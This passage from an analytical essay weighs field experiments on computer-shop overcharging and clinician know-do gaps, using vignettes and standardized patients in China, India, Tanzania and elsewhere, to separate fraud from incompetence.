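| Suspects the main board (wrong) | 22 | 84.50 | 5 |
| Call me if it will cost more than 200 euros | 24 | 86.86 | 5 |

The wrong guess and the high price limit more than doubled the price, while the correct guess and the low limit did not reduce it. Without one bill of 450 euros, the average for the wrong guess falls to 67.10 euros. The high limit also raised the median from 33.75 to 70 euros, so a few extreme bills do not explain its effect.

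A shop that charges 70 euros for five minutes' work may be greedy, but it is not committing fraud if it does not claim to have done more. This kind of pricing accounts for much of the increase. Among shops that did not claim an unneeded repair, the average price is still about 68 euros with the high limit, compared with 35 euros when the customer mentioned neither a cause nor a price.

The claims of unneeded repairs are therefore better evidence of fraud than the prices. The laptops had no other fault, so a shop that claimed to have repaired something else had either done needless work or billed for work it had not done. Of the 71 shops that received one of the first three scripts, 5 made such a claim (7 per cent), compared with 10 of the 46 that received one of the last two (22 per cent), a statistically significant difference. The average bill in those ten cases was 174 euros, compared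 with 74.

The ten shops could have made an honest mistake. A technician who wrongly blames the main board might take out the memory modules to reach it, solder something, and press the modules firmly back in. Pressing them in would fix the laptop, but he would believe the soldering had done it. This mistake is more likely when the customer has already blamed the main board, so the rate of honest error may differ between the group whose customers guessed wrong and the other groups.

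The high price limit is a cleaner test because the customer did not suggest a cause, and a willingness to spend 200 euros gives a technician no reason to suspect the main board. Yet four of the five shops that claimed an unneeded repair in this group said they had worked on the main board, while none of the five that claimed one in the first three groups did. One shop in the high-limit group charged 199 euros for repairing a hairline crack with infrared soldering. All five bills in that group were between 108.50 and 199 euros, within the customer's limit. Five cases are few, but it is hard to think of an honest mistake that would produce them.

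### Checking that the fault was easy

The argument depends on the fault being as easy to diagnose as the researchers thought. In 2022 they described it to 30 repair shops, about a third of which had taken part in the experiment, and 28 called it easy or very easy. Twenty-six thought that a customer's wrong guess about the main board would probably or certainly not make the job take longer, which makes it less likely that the higher bills reflected extra work.

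However, the question already included the cause, loose memory modules, and a fault sounds easier once the answer is known. The repair record is better evidence of how easy the fault was. Only 3 of the 119 shops failed to repair the laptop, and in a second round in Berlin, all 58 shops succeeded.

A British test by the consumer magazine Which?, described in ITPro's *Users are being overcharged for PC repairs*, shows why such a check is needed. The magazine's testers gave laptops a software fault that they considered easy to fix, then took them to high-street repair shops. The shops repaired only 40 per cent of the laptops and asked many customers to buy a new hard drive. The fault may have been harder than the testers believed, or the shops may not have tried, or they may have preferred to sell a drive. When most shops fail to fix a fault, we cannot rule out incompetence just because the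 testers considered it easy.

### Why the baseline bills are weaker evidence

Kerschbamer and colleagues also estimate how many shops mistreated customers who described only the symptoms. German repair shops usually charge a diagnosis fee, and often deduct it if the customer goes ahead with the repair. Pressing the modules back in takes almost no extra time, so the researchers regard the diagnosis fee as a fair price for the whole job. The fees they found for 62 shops averaged 36.47 euros. In the group without a guess or a price limit, 10 of 24 shops (42 per cent) charged more than this average, and the researchers conclude that roughly 40 per cent of prices indicate mistreatment.

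This inference is weak because fees differ between shops. If every shop honestly charged exactly its own diagnosis fee, and the fees were spread evenly around the average, about half of the shops would still charge more than the average. A market without any mistreatment might therefore produce a result of 42 per cent. Comparing each bill with that shop's own fee would be more informative.

The comparison between groups does not have this problem. Because the researchers assigned the scripts at random, shops with high rents or high fees were as likely to receive one script as another. The groups still differed by chance, with one-person businesses making up 54 per cent of the first group but 21 per cent of the group with the high price limit. These businesses tended to charge more, if anything, so the imbalance would make the effect look smaller. When the researchers adjusted for this imbalance,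 local rents and competition, the estimated effect of the high limit rose from 49 to 55 euros.

Kerschbamer and colleagues cite another experiment as evidence that ordinary customers pay too much. Hall and colleagues (2019) compared two groups of customers. One group said they had no idea what was wrong, and the other asked the shop to replace the specific part that was causing the problem. Prices were about 40 per cent higher for the first group. However, the shop also had to find the fault for these customers, so the difference may include a fair charge for diagnosis.

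Online reviews also help distinguish dishonest shops from expensive ones. Badly rated shops raised their prices especially sharply when the customer made the wrong guess or allowed up to 200 euros. This suggests that they were taking advantage of customers who seemed easy to exploit, since shops that were merely expensive should charge every kind of customer more by about the same amount. In Berlin, where all customers used the same script, shops rated below the median charged 59.52 euros on average and better-rated shops 43.48. Ratings depended largely on whether the staff were friendly and the repair worked, but they also gave some indication of a shop's prices.

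### What happens with a harder fault

Kerschbamer and colleagues describe an experiment by Bindra, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2021) that tested whether German computer shops treat a customer better if she mentions that she has already been to another expert. The customers brought in a more difficult fault because their story would have been implausible with an easy one, which the first shop would have fixed.

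Mentioning the earlier visit neither increased the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price, though a dishonest shop might be expected to be more careful with a customer who has another opinion to compare. As with Schneider's repeat customers, incompetence could explain this, but the shop's strategy could too. A customer who has already spent time and money on one visit is unlikely to want a third, so the shop may expect her to accept whatever it recommends.

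Only 75 per cent of the shops repaired the harder fault, compared with 98 per cent for the loose memory modules. Kerschbamer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment therefore cannot cleanly separate incompetence from fraud. Some of the shops that failed may have lacked the skill, while others may not have thought the job was worth the effort. The repair also required spare parts, so a high bill might reflect an expensive part rather than dishonesty.

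An easy fault avoids these problems by excluding most of the jobs that an honest technician would get wrong. The 98 per cent success rate therefore results from the researchers' choice of fault and is weak evidence of how competent computer shops are in general. For the same reason, the experiments are good evidence that some sellers cheat, and cheat more when it looks safe or profitable, but they cannot show how much of all bad service is fraud.

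As in the garage tests, the ratio of error to fraud depends on the choice of fault. Suppose that one customer in ten pays for a repair that the shop made up, whatever the fault, and that all failed repairs are honest failures affecting other customers. If all computers had loose memory modules, about 2 per cent of repairs would fail, and fraud would account for 10 of every 12 cases of bad service, or 83 per cent. If they all had a fault as difficult as the one in the second-opinion experiment, 25 per cent would fail, and fraud would account for 10 of every 35 cases, or 29 per cent, even though the shops were just as dishonest. The rate of fraud could also change with the fault, because a harder fault may make fraud easier to hide. To estimate the true share, researchers would have to plant faults in the proportions in which customers bring them in and find another way to tell honest failures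 from dishonest ones.

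## Comparing what clinicians know with what they do

When a computer shop fails to repair a laptop, researchers can only guess whether its technician could have done the job. But medical researchers can return to the same clinician a few weeks later and present the same case as a vignette to see whether he or she knew what to do.

*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (Sylvia, Xue and colleagues, 2017) used this design in three Chinese provinces. In the summer of 2015, 21 trained local people visited village clinics, township health centres and county hospitals, complaining of a fever and a cough that was not getting better. They mentioned these classic signs of tuberculosis only if the doctor asked: a cough that had lasted two to three weeks, night sweats, and loss of weight and appetite. They paid the usual fee and bought whatever the doctor prescribed.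 Afterwards they answered a questionnaire about the visit, and the researchers checked their answers against a hidden recording.

In September, pairs of researchers took a vignette of the same patient to the village and township doctors. One researcher openly played the patient, and the other wrote down what the doctor asked, tested and prescribed. The second researcher also told the doctor to proceed as with a real patient, and that the patient would answer any question and follow any instruction.

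Sylvia and colleagues scored both encounters by the same standard. They counted a case as correctly managed if the doctor ordered a chest X-ray or a test of the patient's sputum (coughed-up mucus), or referred the patient to a higher-level facility. The standard was lenient, since a doctor who also prescribed useless antibiotics still passed.

If researchers mark practice more strictly than knowledge, the marking itself creates a gap. For *Know-do gap for sick child care and drivers of knowledge and practice* (2023), Daka, Wordofa and Woldie interviewed health workers in Ethiopia and then watched them treat sick children. In the interviews, 88 per cent knew how to manage pneumonia, but only 16 per cent did so in practice. To pass, however, a worker had to answer correctly only once in the interview but treat every observed child correctly. A worker who treats each child correctly 70 per cent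 of the time would get three in a row right only about a third of the time. Daka and colleagues also counted workers who failed both tests as having a know-do gap, although ignorance could explain those failures.

### The Delhi studies

Jishnu Das and Jeffrey Hammer were among the first to compare what clinicians in a developing country know with what they do. *Strained Mercy* (Das and Hammer, 2004) cites a 1991 study by Rethans and colleagues that sent standardized patients to doctors, followed up with vignettes, and found that the doctors' practice differed from their competence. It also cites a 2003 study by Leonard, which found that physicians did fewer physical examinations in the clinic than in a vignette of the same case.

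Das and Hammer studied 205 medical providers in Delhi, some without formal medical training. Each provider worked through five vignettes, including an infant with simple diarrhoea, an adult with a viral sore throat and a man with tuberculosis. An interviewer later spent a day in each provider's clinic and recorded what happened with real patients.

Many providers did badly even in the vignettes. For the infant with diarrhoea, the right treatment was a rehydration drink, without antibiotics or drugs that slow the gut. A provider of average competence had less than a 30 per cent chance of recommending this, and the most competent had less than 60 per cent. These wrong answers point to mistaken beliefs rather than overselling.

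Providers did even worse in practice than in the vignettes. They spent about three minutes with each patient and often left out steps they had described in the vignettes. Das and Hammer's later paper, *Money for nothing* (2007), found that doctors who knew more also did more, but that doctors generally did less than they knew how to do.

The design had two weaknesses. The providers could see the interviewer and may have worked harder than usual, which would make the gap between knowledge and practice look too small. The real patients also had different illnesses from those in the vignettes, so the two measures did not cover the same cases. A disguised patient with the same illness as the vignette solves both problems.

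### Dividing the failures

In the Chinese tuberculosis study, village and township doctors correctly managed 81 per cent of the vignettes but only 36 per cent of the disguised patients, a know-do gap of 45 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 53).

Doctors failed in 64 of every 100 visits. Nineteen in 100 doctors failed the vignette, and if all of them also failed with the patient, lack of knowledge explains 19 of the 64 failures. The other 45, or about 70 per cent, came from doctors who had shown on the vignette they knew what to do.

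This calculation assumes that nobody who failed the vignette treated the patient correctly. To see what happens without the assumption, write $V$ for the share of doctors who pass the vignette, $P$ for the share who handle the disguised patient correctly, and $x$ for the share who fail the vignette but handle the patient correctly. Then

$$\text{failed both} = 1 - V - x, \qquad \text{passed the vignette but failed the patient} = V - P + x.$$

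A doctor might do the right thing without knowing it by referring every puzzling patient to a hospital. For each such doctor, the number of failures due to ignorance is one lower and the number due to other causes is one higher. In the Chinese study, the share of such doctors, $x$, can be anything from 0 to 19 per cent, so ignorance explains between 0 and 19 of the 64 failures, and other causes explain the remaining 45 to 64. If vignette results were unrelated to practice, $x$ would be 19 per cent of 36 per cent, or about 7 per cent. Ignorance would then explain 12 failures and other causes 52.

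The know-do gap is a lower bound on the share of visits that failed even though the doctor had passed the vignette. It is also a lower bound on the share that failed even though the doctor knew what to do, but only if the vignette does not overstate what doctors know.

### The same doctors in both tests

The assumption can be checked against data from the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. *The “Know-Do” gap in primary medical care*, a 2016 presentation by the economists Hammer, Das and Mohpal, cross-tabulates what doctors did in vignettes against what they did with disguised patients. The cases were asthma, unstable angina (chest pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart) and diarrhoea in a child who was at home. The table gives the results for doctors with a medical degree. "Too much" seems to mean the correct treatment plus something unnecessary.

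| Result in the vignette | Patient treated correctly | Patient given too much | Patient treated wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 46 | 44 | 115 |
| Too much | 42 | 114 | 81 | 237 |
| Wrong | 1 | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 68 | 168 | 130 | 366 |

If only exactly correct treatment counts as a pass, the assumption fails badly. Doctors passed 115 vignettes (31 per cent) and treated 68 patients correctly (19 per cent), a gap of 13 points. In 90 cases the doctor passed the vignette but failed with the patient, and in 43 cases the doctor failed the vignette but treated the patient correctly. These results partly cancel out, so the gap is only about half as large as the number of failures by doctors who had passed the vignette.

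The assumption nearly holds if treatment with unnecessary extras also counts as a pass. Doctors passed the vignette but failed with the patient in 125 cases, and did the reverse in only nine. Sylvia and colleagues also ignored unnecessary medicines, so their division into 19 and 45 is probably about right, although the countries and illnesses differ.

The table also gives evidence about fraud. Doctors overtreated 168 patients. In 114 of these cases (68 per cent), they had also recommended too much in the vignette, where they had nothing to sell. In 46 (27 per cent), they had given the correct answer in the vignette. Hammer and colleagues suggest that only these 46, about an eighth of all cases in the table, fit the economists' picture of an expert who exploits an ignorant customer. They add that public and private doctors differed little in this, although private doctors normally have more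 to gain from selling medicine.

Yet the vignette answers were a weak predictor of how these doctors treated patients. Those who had answered correctly overtreated 40 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for those who had overtreated in the vignette, and chance could explain the difference. One vignette may be a poor measure of what a doctor believes, or beliefs may have little effect on treatment, in which case some of the 114 would have sold the extra medicine even if they had known it was unnecessary. The 46 cases are therefore not a firm upper limit on fraud.

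### Where knowledge is the larger shortfall

*Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019), a paired study in Delhi, found a larger gap than the one in China. Clinicians in Delhi ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test 62 percentage points more often in the vignette than with the disguised patient, compared with 47 points in China. This means that at least 62 of every 100 visits in Delhi ended without a test that the same clinician ordered in the vignette. The Delhi sample was small, with 69 providers.

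Mohanan and colleagues (2015) studied childhood diarrhoea and pneumonia in rural India. Clarke-Deelder, Amor Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Know-do gaps in the clinical management of childhood illness*, report that 72 per cent of providers in that study said they would give oral rehydration solution, a drink of salts and sugar, to a child with dehydration, but only 17 per cent gave it when a standardized patient visited. VICE News reported that none of 178 providers offered correct therapy to a father who said his toddler had diarrhoea. Both figures can be right if correct therapy also meant leaving out unnecessary or harmful drugs.

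For other illnesses, many clinicians failed the vignette too. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, studied diabetes and angina in village clinics and township health centres in Sichuan, China. They reversed the order, giving clinicians the vignettes first and sending the disguised patients a month later. The diabetes patient began by saying they had been very thirsty, and the angina patient complained of chest pains.

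The table compares these results with those for tuberculosis and diarrhoea. The last column shows how many failures could be due to ignorance. This calculation needs no assumption about $x$, but it treats each pair of percentages as coming from the same clinicians.

| Task | Correct in the vignette (%) | Correct with the patient (%) | Failed with the patient (%) | Failed both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
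| Manage tuberculosis (Sylvia and colleagues) | 81 | 36 | 64 | 0 to 19 |
| Give rehydration solution (Mohanan and colleagues) | 72 | 17 | 83 | 11 to 28 |
| Recognise diabetes (Meng and colleagues) | 95 | 80 | 20 | 0 to 5 |
| Identify it as type 2 (Meng and colleagues) | 30 | 4 | 96 | 65 to 70 |
| Treat diabetes correctly (Meng and colleagues) | 34 | 34 | 66 | 32 to 66 |
| Diagnose angina (Meng and colleagues) | 17 | 20 | 80 | 63 to 80 |
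| Treat angina correctly (Meng and colleagues) | 73 | 60 | 40 | 0 to 27 |

Lack of knowledge is clearly the larger problem in diagnosing angina. Most clinicians could not diagnose it even when a researcher asked them in person, and at least 63 of the 80 failures came from clinicians who also failed the vignette. Lack of knowledge is also the larger problem in identifying type 2 diabetes, though this failure may be less serious because four in five clinicians told the disguised patient that the condition was diabetes, and some may have seen no reason to mention the type.

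For tuberculosis and diarrhoea, clinicians fall short more in what they do than in what they know. Most can name the simple action these cases need, such as ordering an X-ray or giving oral rehydration salts. Angina was also much easier to treat correctly than to diagnose, probably because clinicians could refer the patient to a hospital without knowing what was wrong.

The two rows on treatment show how little can be learned from the gap alone. The gap for treating diabetes is zero because a third of clinicians passed each test, but they may not have been the same clinicians. Clinicians who also failed the vignette may account for anywhere from about half to all of the failures with patients.

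Meng and colleagues also found a large gap between knowledge and practice in prescribing for diabetes. Among clinicians who prescribed anything, 95 per cent chose a correct medicine in the vignette and 52 per cent did so with the patient. The gap is wider among all 94 clinicians, because fewer of them prescribed anything to the patient. Of the 94, 73 (78 per cent) prescribed a correct medicine in the vignette and 22 (23 per cent) did so with the patient.

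The most recent comparison, by Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, covers 2,212 sick children in Burundi, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Nigeria. The data date from 2013 to 2015. The researchers openly observed consultations with real children instead of sending disguised patients. They counted a know-do gap only when a clinician passed the vignette but did not give the treatment, so cases where a clinician failed the vignette but gave the treatment could not offset the gap.

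For malaria, pneumonia and dehydration, lack of knowledge explained between 0 and 40 per cent of the failures, depending on the country and illness. These failures are hard to blame on a missed diagnosis, because the researchers took the clinician's own diagnosis as correct. In Nigeria, about half of the children a clinician had just diagnosed with malaria did not get a malaria drug.

The study also found that between 5 and 23 per cent of children, depending on the country and illness, got the right treatment from a clinician who had failed the vignette. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues suggest that some clinicians recognise an illness better in a real child than in a description, that some give antibiotics whether or not they think them necessary, and that a colleague or a parent may have prompted the right choice.

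### Why the gap is not a measure of fraud

A doctor who passes the tuberculosis vignette can recognise the disease, but may not have recognised it in the disguised patient. The patient mentioned the length of the cough, the night sweats and the weight loss only if the doctor asked. On average, village doctors asked 26 per cent of the essential questions and township doctors 38 per cent. A doctor who never learned that the cough had lasted for weeks may sincerely have thought it was a cold. If he knew what to ask but did not bother, he missed the disease through low effort.

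The diabetes study found a similar pattern. Clinicians covered 42 per cent of the essential questions and examinations in the vignette but only 27 per cent with the patient. They missed more than half even in the vignette, so ignorance and low effort probably both played a part.

Queues are unlikely to explain why doctors in rural China skipped questions. The disguised patients found on average about one other person waiting at township centres and fewer at village clinics. The doctors spent 10 to 12 minutes with each patient, which gave them time to ask how long the cough had lasted.

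Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, tested the effect of crowding in Nairobi by sending three or four disguised patients to each facility on different days. Clinicians at busier facilities asked fewer questions, but clinicians at the same facility did not ask fewer when it was busier. The gap between facilities therefore probably reflects differences other than time pressure. In Mumbai, the researchers randomly assigned visits to the morning or the evening, and clinicians managed fewer cases correctly in the evening. They knew as much in the evening as in the morning, but tiredness or a wish to go home could have reduced their effort.

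A clinician may know the right treatment but be unable to provide it. In China, township centres with an X-ray machine and someone to operate it managed 46 per cent of the disguised patients correctly, compared with 28 per cent at the other centres. Missing equipment can explain only part of the gap between knowledge and practice, because more than half of the visits failed even where the machine was available, and a doctor without one could have referred the patient. Clarke-Deelder and colleagues found similar gaps when they looked only at facilities with the relevant medicine in stock. In Ethiopia, however, health workers were more likely to treat children correctly if they had the medicines.

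Other clinicians do what they think patients want. Das interviewed a popular practitioner in West Delhi, Dr S., who estimated that he and his wife saw 200 to 400 patients a day. For children with diarrhoea, he recommended water with salt and sugar but also gave two drugs against infection and one that slows the gut. When Das asked whether the water with salt and sugar was enough on its own, Dr S. replied that a mother who got nothing else would never come back. He said she would go to another doctor, get all the medicines and think that doctor was better.

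Dr S.'s behavior is hard to classify. He knowingly gave unnecessary drugs and kept customers by doing so, which comes close to fraud. But he said that he charged only about two rupees and gave the medicines free, and he thought he was meeting his patients' wishes rather than deceiving them. He may also have been wrong about what mothers wanted. A vignette would record only that he knew the right treatment and did something else.

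Profit could plausibly explain some of the antibiotics prescribed in the Chinese study. Doctors' pay there depended partly on drug sales, which gave them a reason to prescribe more and to keep patients rather than refer them. Village and township doctors gave antibiotics to 64 per cent of the disguised patients but prescribed them in only 40 per cent of the vignettes. At least 24 of every 64 prescriptions therefore came from doctors who had not prescribed an antibiotic in the vignette. The other 40 could all have come from doctors who thought antibiotics were right for this patient. Kwan and colleagues conclude that both poor knowledge and financial incentives lead to unnecessary medicines. But doctors would produce the same pattern if they expected patients to be disappointed without a prescription. Experiments that vary the patient's request or the doctor's profit can separate these explanations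 better than a vignette can.

Some of the other failures probably cost the clinician money. In the diabetes study, township clinicians prescribed medicine in 85 per cent of the vignettes but to only 27 per cent of the disguised patients. A clinician trying to sell drugs would have prescribed more often to the patients than in the vignettes. The clinicians may have been careless, or they may have wanted a blood test before prescribing.

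### How far to trust the vignettes

A vignette can exaggerate what a clinician would notice on an ordinary day. Most people with a cough do not have tuberculosis, so a village doctor reasonably expects a cold. But when researchers travel to the village to describe a cough, the doctor will suspect something more serious. Part of the know-do gap may therefore reflect differences in alertness rather than in willingness to work. Ordering an X-ray is also easier in a vignette, because the imaginary patient has already agreed to follow every instruction and will not complain about the cost or the journey.

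Prompting can make the test even easier. In Clarke-Deelder and colleagues' study, interviewers in the Congo read out a list of possible treatments, whereas clinicians in Nigeria had to think of the treatment themselves. For dehydration, 95 per cent of clinicians chose fluids in the Congo and 64 per cent in Nigeria, as expected if the list helped. For malaria, though, clinicians in the two countries did about equally well, at 84 and 86 per cent.

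Some evidence suggests that vignettes measure real competence. Das and Hammer had three panels of physicians, two from South Asia and one from the United States, judge the treatments independently, and the panels almost always agreed on what was right. Better-trained clinicians also tend to do better on vignettes. In Sichuan, 48 per cent of township clinicians identified type 2 diabetes in the vignette, compared with 28 per cent of the less qualified village clinicians.

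Hammer and colleagues estimate that, for providers without a medical degree in Madhya Pradesh, knowing the right treatment raises the chance of giving it by about 40 percentage points, though they warn that measurement error makes this hard to estimate. The cross-table suggests a much weaker link between knowledge and practice for doctors with a degree. Vignettes seem better at measuring the average knowledge of a group than at showing whether a particular doctor who gave the wrong treatment knew the right one.

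The order of the two tests may also matter. In Sichuan, the vignette came first and could have reminded clinicians of questions to ask a month later, which would make the gap look too small. In the tuberculosis study, doctors saw the disguised patient first and may have thought about the case before the vignette. A study that randomly assigned the order could measure both effects.

### How far to trust the disguised patients

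A doctor who recognises a disguised patient may take more care than usual. In the Chinese tuberculosis study, the doctors had agreed about five weeks beforehand to receive such a patient sometime in the next six months. When the researchers later asked, 9 of 243 doctors (4 per cent) said they had suspected someone, and only six of their descriptions matched the actual patient. Even if all nine had managed the case correctly only because they were suspicious, the true success rate would be just 4 points lower, which would make the know-do gap larger.

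The standardized patients' reports seem reliable too. Kwan and colleagues say that a validation study of four tuberculosis cases in India compared the reports with audio recordings and confirmed that the patients remembered their visits accurately. In China, Sylvia and colleagues assigned standardized patients to doctors at random, and differences between the patients explained only 7 per cent of the variation in correct management.

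But actors differ from real patients in ways that training cannot remove. They describe their symptoms clearly, whereas a real patient may give a confused account that misleads the doctor. They also avoid invasive tests, so researchers do not see what the doctor would have done with the results.

Sylvia and colleagues tried to fill this gap at the county hospitals, where doctors had ordered an X-ray for 90 per cent of the disguised patients. The researchers later showed the doctors an X-ray from a real tuberculosis patient with matching symptoms. Only 32 per cent of those who had ordered an X-ray for the disguised patient mentioned tuberculosis as a possible diagnosis. Some doctors may order X-rays routinely, so a visit could count as correct even if the doctor never suspected tuberculosis.

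Each disguised patient was also a stranger who came only once, and a doctor might treat a familiar patient differently. Some doctors may have meant to try an ordinary antibiotic first and order the X-ray if the cough persisted. This would be reasonable, since most coughing patients do not have the disease, but it depends on a return visit, which only 11 per cent of village and township doctors requested. Even if all of these doctors had failed the case on the first visit and would have managed it correctly on the second, the success rate would rise from 36 to 47 per cent, still 34 points below the result in the vignettes.

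## The same clinicians under different pay, observation and training

Some researchers do not test knowledge separately, because describing an examination in a vignette is easier than carrying it out. Instead, they change the conditions in which a clinician works and see whether the care changes too.

Suppose a doctor handles a complaint correctly in 50 of 100 visits at one clinic and in 70 of 100 at another. He has the same skill in both places, so he could have avoided about 20 of the 50 failures at the first clinic. The other 30 are ambiguous, because he may not know enough to get those cases right or he may cut the same corners at both clinics. The difference between the settings is therefore a lower bound on the failures he had the skill to avoid. If there is no difference, he may lack the skill, or the second clinic may have given him too little reason to change.

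Researchers can test for incompetence by training a randomly chosen group of clinicians without changing their pay or supervision. If the group then does better than the rest, lack of knowledge caused some of the earlier failures. This inference is slightly less secure, because a course can also encourage clinicians to try harder.

### Public and private providers in Madhya Pradesh

In rural Madhya Pradesh, public clinics charge patients nothing or a few rupees and pay their staff a fixed salary, while private providers live on patients' fees. Das, Holla and colleagues (2015), in *Quality and Accountability in Healthcare Delivery*, trained 22 local people to pose as patients and sent them on more than 1,100 visits to both kinds of clinic. They presented angina, asthma and a child's diarrhoea, the three illnesses in the earlier cross-table.

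The first comparison covered a nearly representative sample of 36 public and 188 private providers. Most providers in both sectors had no medical training, though a quarter of the public ones had a medical degree, compared with 7 per cent of the private ones. The private providers still spent longer with each patient and completed more of a checklist of essential questions and examinations. They were also as likely as the public providers to give the correct treatment, but only 27 per cent of the public providers did so, and only 4 per cent named the correct illness.

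In this comparison, the clinicians differ as well as the pay. Private providers had less training but more reason to please the patient, and these two differences may have cancelled out in the treatment results.

### The same doctors in two clinics

The second comparison is between the same doctors' public and private work. Of 103 public doctors with a medical degree, 72 also ran a private practice. The researchers sent disguised patients with the same illness to these doctors in both places. A consultation cost about 4 rupees at the public clinic and 58 at the private one.

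Most of the figures below come from a presentation of the study under the same title by Das, Holla and colleagues (2016). The private figures for minutes and checklist items are the public average plus the estimated difference, which is adjusted for the illness and the actor. The differences in the representative sample are slightly larger in the 2015 paper.

| Measure | Representative sample, public | Representative sample, private | Same doctors, public clinic | Same doctors, private clinic |
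|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes with the patient | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Checklist items completed (%) | 15 | 22 | 18 | 27 |
| Correct treatment (%) | 27 | about the same | 37 | 53 |

The same doctors spent nearly twice as long with a patient in their private clinics as in their public ones, and completed one and a half times as many checklist items. They took the blood pressure of the patient with chest pain in 22 per cent of public visits and 55 per cent of private ones, listened to the chest of the patient with asthma in 48 and 80 per cent, and asked how often the child with diarrhoea passed stools in 27 and 47 per cent. A doctor with a medical degree knows how to do all of these things, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference.

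These doctors failed to give the correct treatment in 63 of every 100 public visits and 47 of every 100 private ones. They therefore had the skill to avoid at least 16 of the 63 failures in the public clinic, or about a quarter. In the Chinese tuberculosis study, the comparable share, based on the know-do gap, was about 70 per cent. Both results can be right, because doctors do not use their full ability in private clinics either. A doctor who spends three minutes with a patient and completes 27 per cent of the checklist is probably doing less than he could.

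Knowledge mattered too. Private providers in the representative sample, most of them untrained, gave the correct treatment about 27 per cent of the time, while the doctors with a degree gave it 53 per cent of the time in their private clinics. Both groups depended on fees, so how they were paid does not explain the difference. The comparison is rough because the two samples covered different districts and the groups differed in more than training.

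An earlier paper from the same project, *In urban and rural India, a standardized patient study showed low levels* (Das, Holla and colleagues, 2012), seems to contradict this. It found only small differences between trained and untrained providers. According to a World Bank blog post about the project, unqualified providers completed 3 percentage points fewer of the recommended questions and examinations, and were just as likely to treat the patient correctly. But if many trained providers were observed in public clinics, where the same doctors do less than in private practice, low effort could have hidden part of what they knew.

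### Whether the clinics differed in other ways

A doctor's two clinics can differ in their patients, equipment and queues as well as in how he is paid. Disguised patients control for differences in patients better than for differences in equipment or queues, because they told the same story at both clinics.

Equipment does not explain the results either. All the doctors had a stethoscope and a blood pressure cuff at both clinics, and nearly all had a thermometer. Weighing scales were more common at the public clinics, so the difference in equipment should have favoured public patients.

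The public clinics saw about 17 patients a day, compared with fewer than 6 at the private clinics. At 1.6 minutes each, 17 patients take less than half an hour, and giving each of them the three minutes that a private patient got would take about 50 minutes. A daily average could hide a rush, but the researchers also adjusted for the number of patients at the time of the visit, along with the district and the doctor's age and sex. After that adjustment, visits at the private clinics were still about 1.5 minutes longer, and doctors there completed about 9 percentage points more of the checklist.

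Some doctors may have recognised the actors and not taken them seriously. Das and colleagues reply that doctors who spent longer with the patient would then have treated the case correctly less often, because they had more time to see through the act. Those doctors actually treated it correctly more often. That doesn't settle the question, because conscientious doctors probably take longer and also treat patients better, which could hide the effect of a few discoveries. A stronger argument is that recognition could explain the difference between the clinics only if doctors recognised the actors more often at the public clinic, where they spent half as long with them.

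A script cannot control what a doctor infers from where he sees the patient. Someone who pays 58 rupees when she could have paid 4 may seem more worried, and the doctor may therefore take her chest pain more seriously. He would then be responding partly to what he thinks is wrong with her.

A doctor who works at both a free public clinic and a private one may also have a motive for doing poor work at the free one, because dissatisfied patients might follow him to the clinic where he charges. If he holds back for that reason, he is steering patients toward paid care as well as making little effort, which comes close to fraud. Comparing the public work of doctors with and without a private practice would help test this, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

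The two clinics also differ in more than pay. Private patients can take their money elsewhere, while the public system seldom punishes bad work. Das and colleagues report that, nationwide, about 40 per cent of public doctors were absent on a given day in 2010, and more than 80 per cent agreed that their colleagues frequently flouted the rules. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of all these differences, not what would happen if a public clinic simply started to charge fees.

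### More effort, but as many unnecessary drugs

The private clinics were no better at avoiding unnecessary treatment. Depending on the sample, between 70 and 83 per cent of patients got something they did not need, with no significant difference between public and private care. The doctors with two practices also gave as many medicines and used antibiotics as often in one clinic as in the other.

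Private providers who spent longer with the patient, completed more of the checklist or gave the correct treatment charged more, but so did those who gave unnecessary treatment. Unnecessary treatment was linked to higher prices partly because private prices often include the medicines, and more medicines cost more. Even so, a provider who added a useless drug could charge for it. In the public sector, doctors' salaries were unrelated to any measure of the quality of their care.

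Patients can see how long a doctor spends with them and whether he uses his stethoscope. They have much more trouble judging whether they needed the third medicine. This may be why paying patients got more effort but no fewer unnecessary drugs.

The same doctors overtreated just as often on a salary, but Das and colleagues propose a model in which profit can affect overtreatment even when the rates are equal. The doctor first decides how carefully to examine the patient and then chooses a treatment. A careful examination leaves him less uncertain about the illness, so he has less reason to prescribe for several illnesses at once. His choice of treatment also depends on his wish to cure the patient, what he earns from the medicines and what the patient wants.

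Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hurried public doctor gives unnecessary drugs to 80 per cent of his patients because he has not found out what is wrong with them. In his private clinic, better examinations alone would reduce this to 65 per cent, but the profit on medicines raises it back to 80. Profit then causes nearly a fifth of the private clinic's overtreatment, even though the two rates are identical. The study does not let us distinguish this case from one in which neither profit nor better examinations affect the rate.

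It does show that overtreatment can be very common without a profit on each sale. The public doctors earned nothing extra from the drugs they gave out, so most of their overtreatment must have had another cause, such as a mistaken belief, a hurried diagnosis or a wish to satisfy the patient.

### Clinicians in Tanzania with an observer in the room

An observer can change a clinician's behaviour without changing the clinic, the patients or the pay. People work differently when they know that someone is studying them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect and usually treat it as a nuisance. Kenneth Leonard, an economist, and Melkiory Masatu, a Tanzanian doctor, used it to measure how much better clinicians could work than they normally did.

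Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, studied clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They asked patients who had just left the consulting room what the clinician had done. Patients could answer whether or not anyone had watched the consultation, so the researchers could compare the clinician's work before and after the observer arrived.

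The quality of care was steady until the observer came in, then jumped by 13 percentage points and fell steadily. Between the 10th and 15th consultations, it began to look like the care patients had received before the observer arrived.

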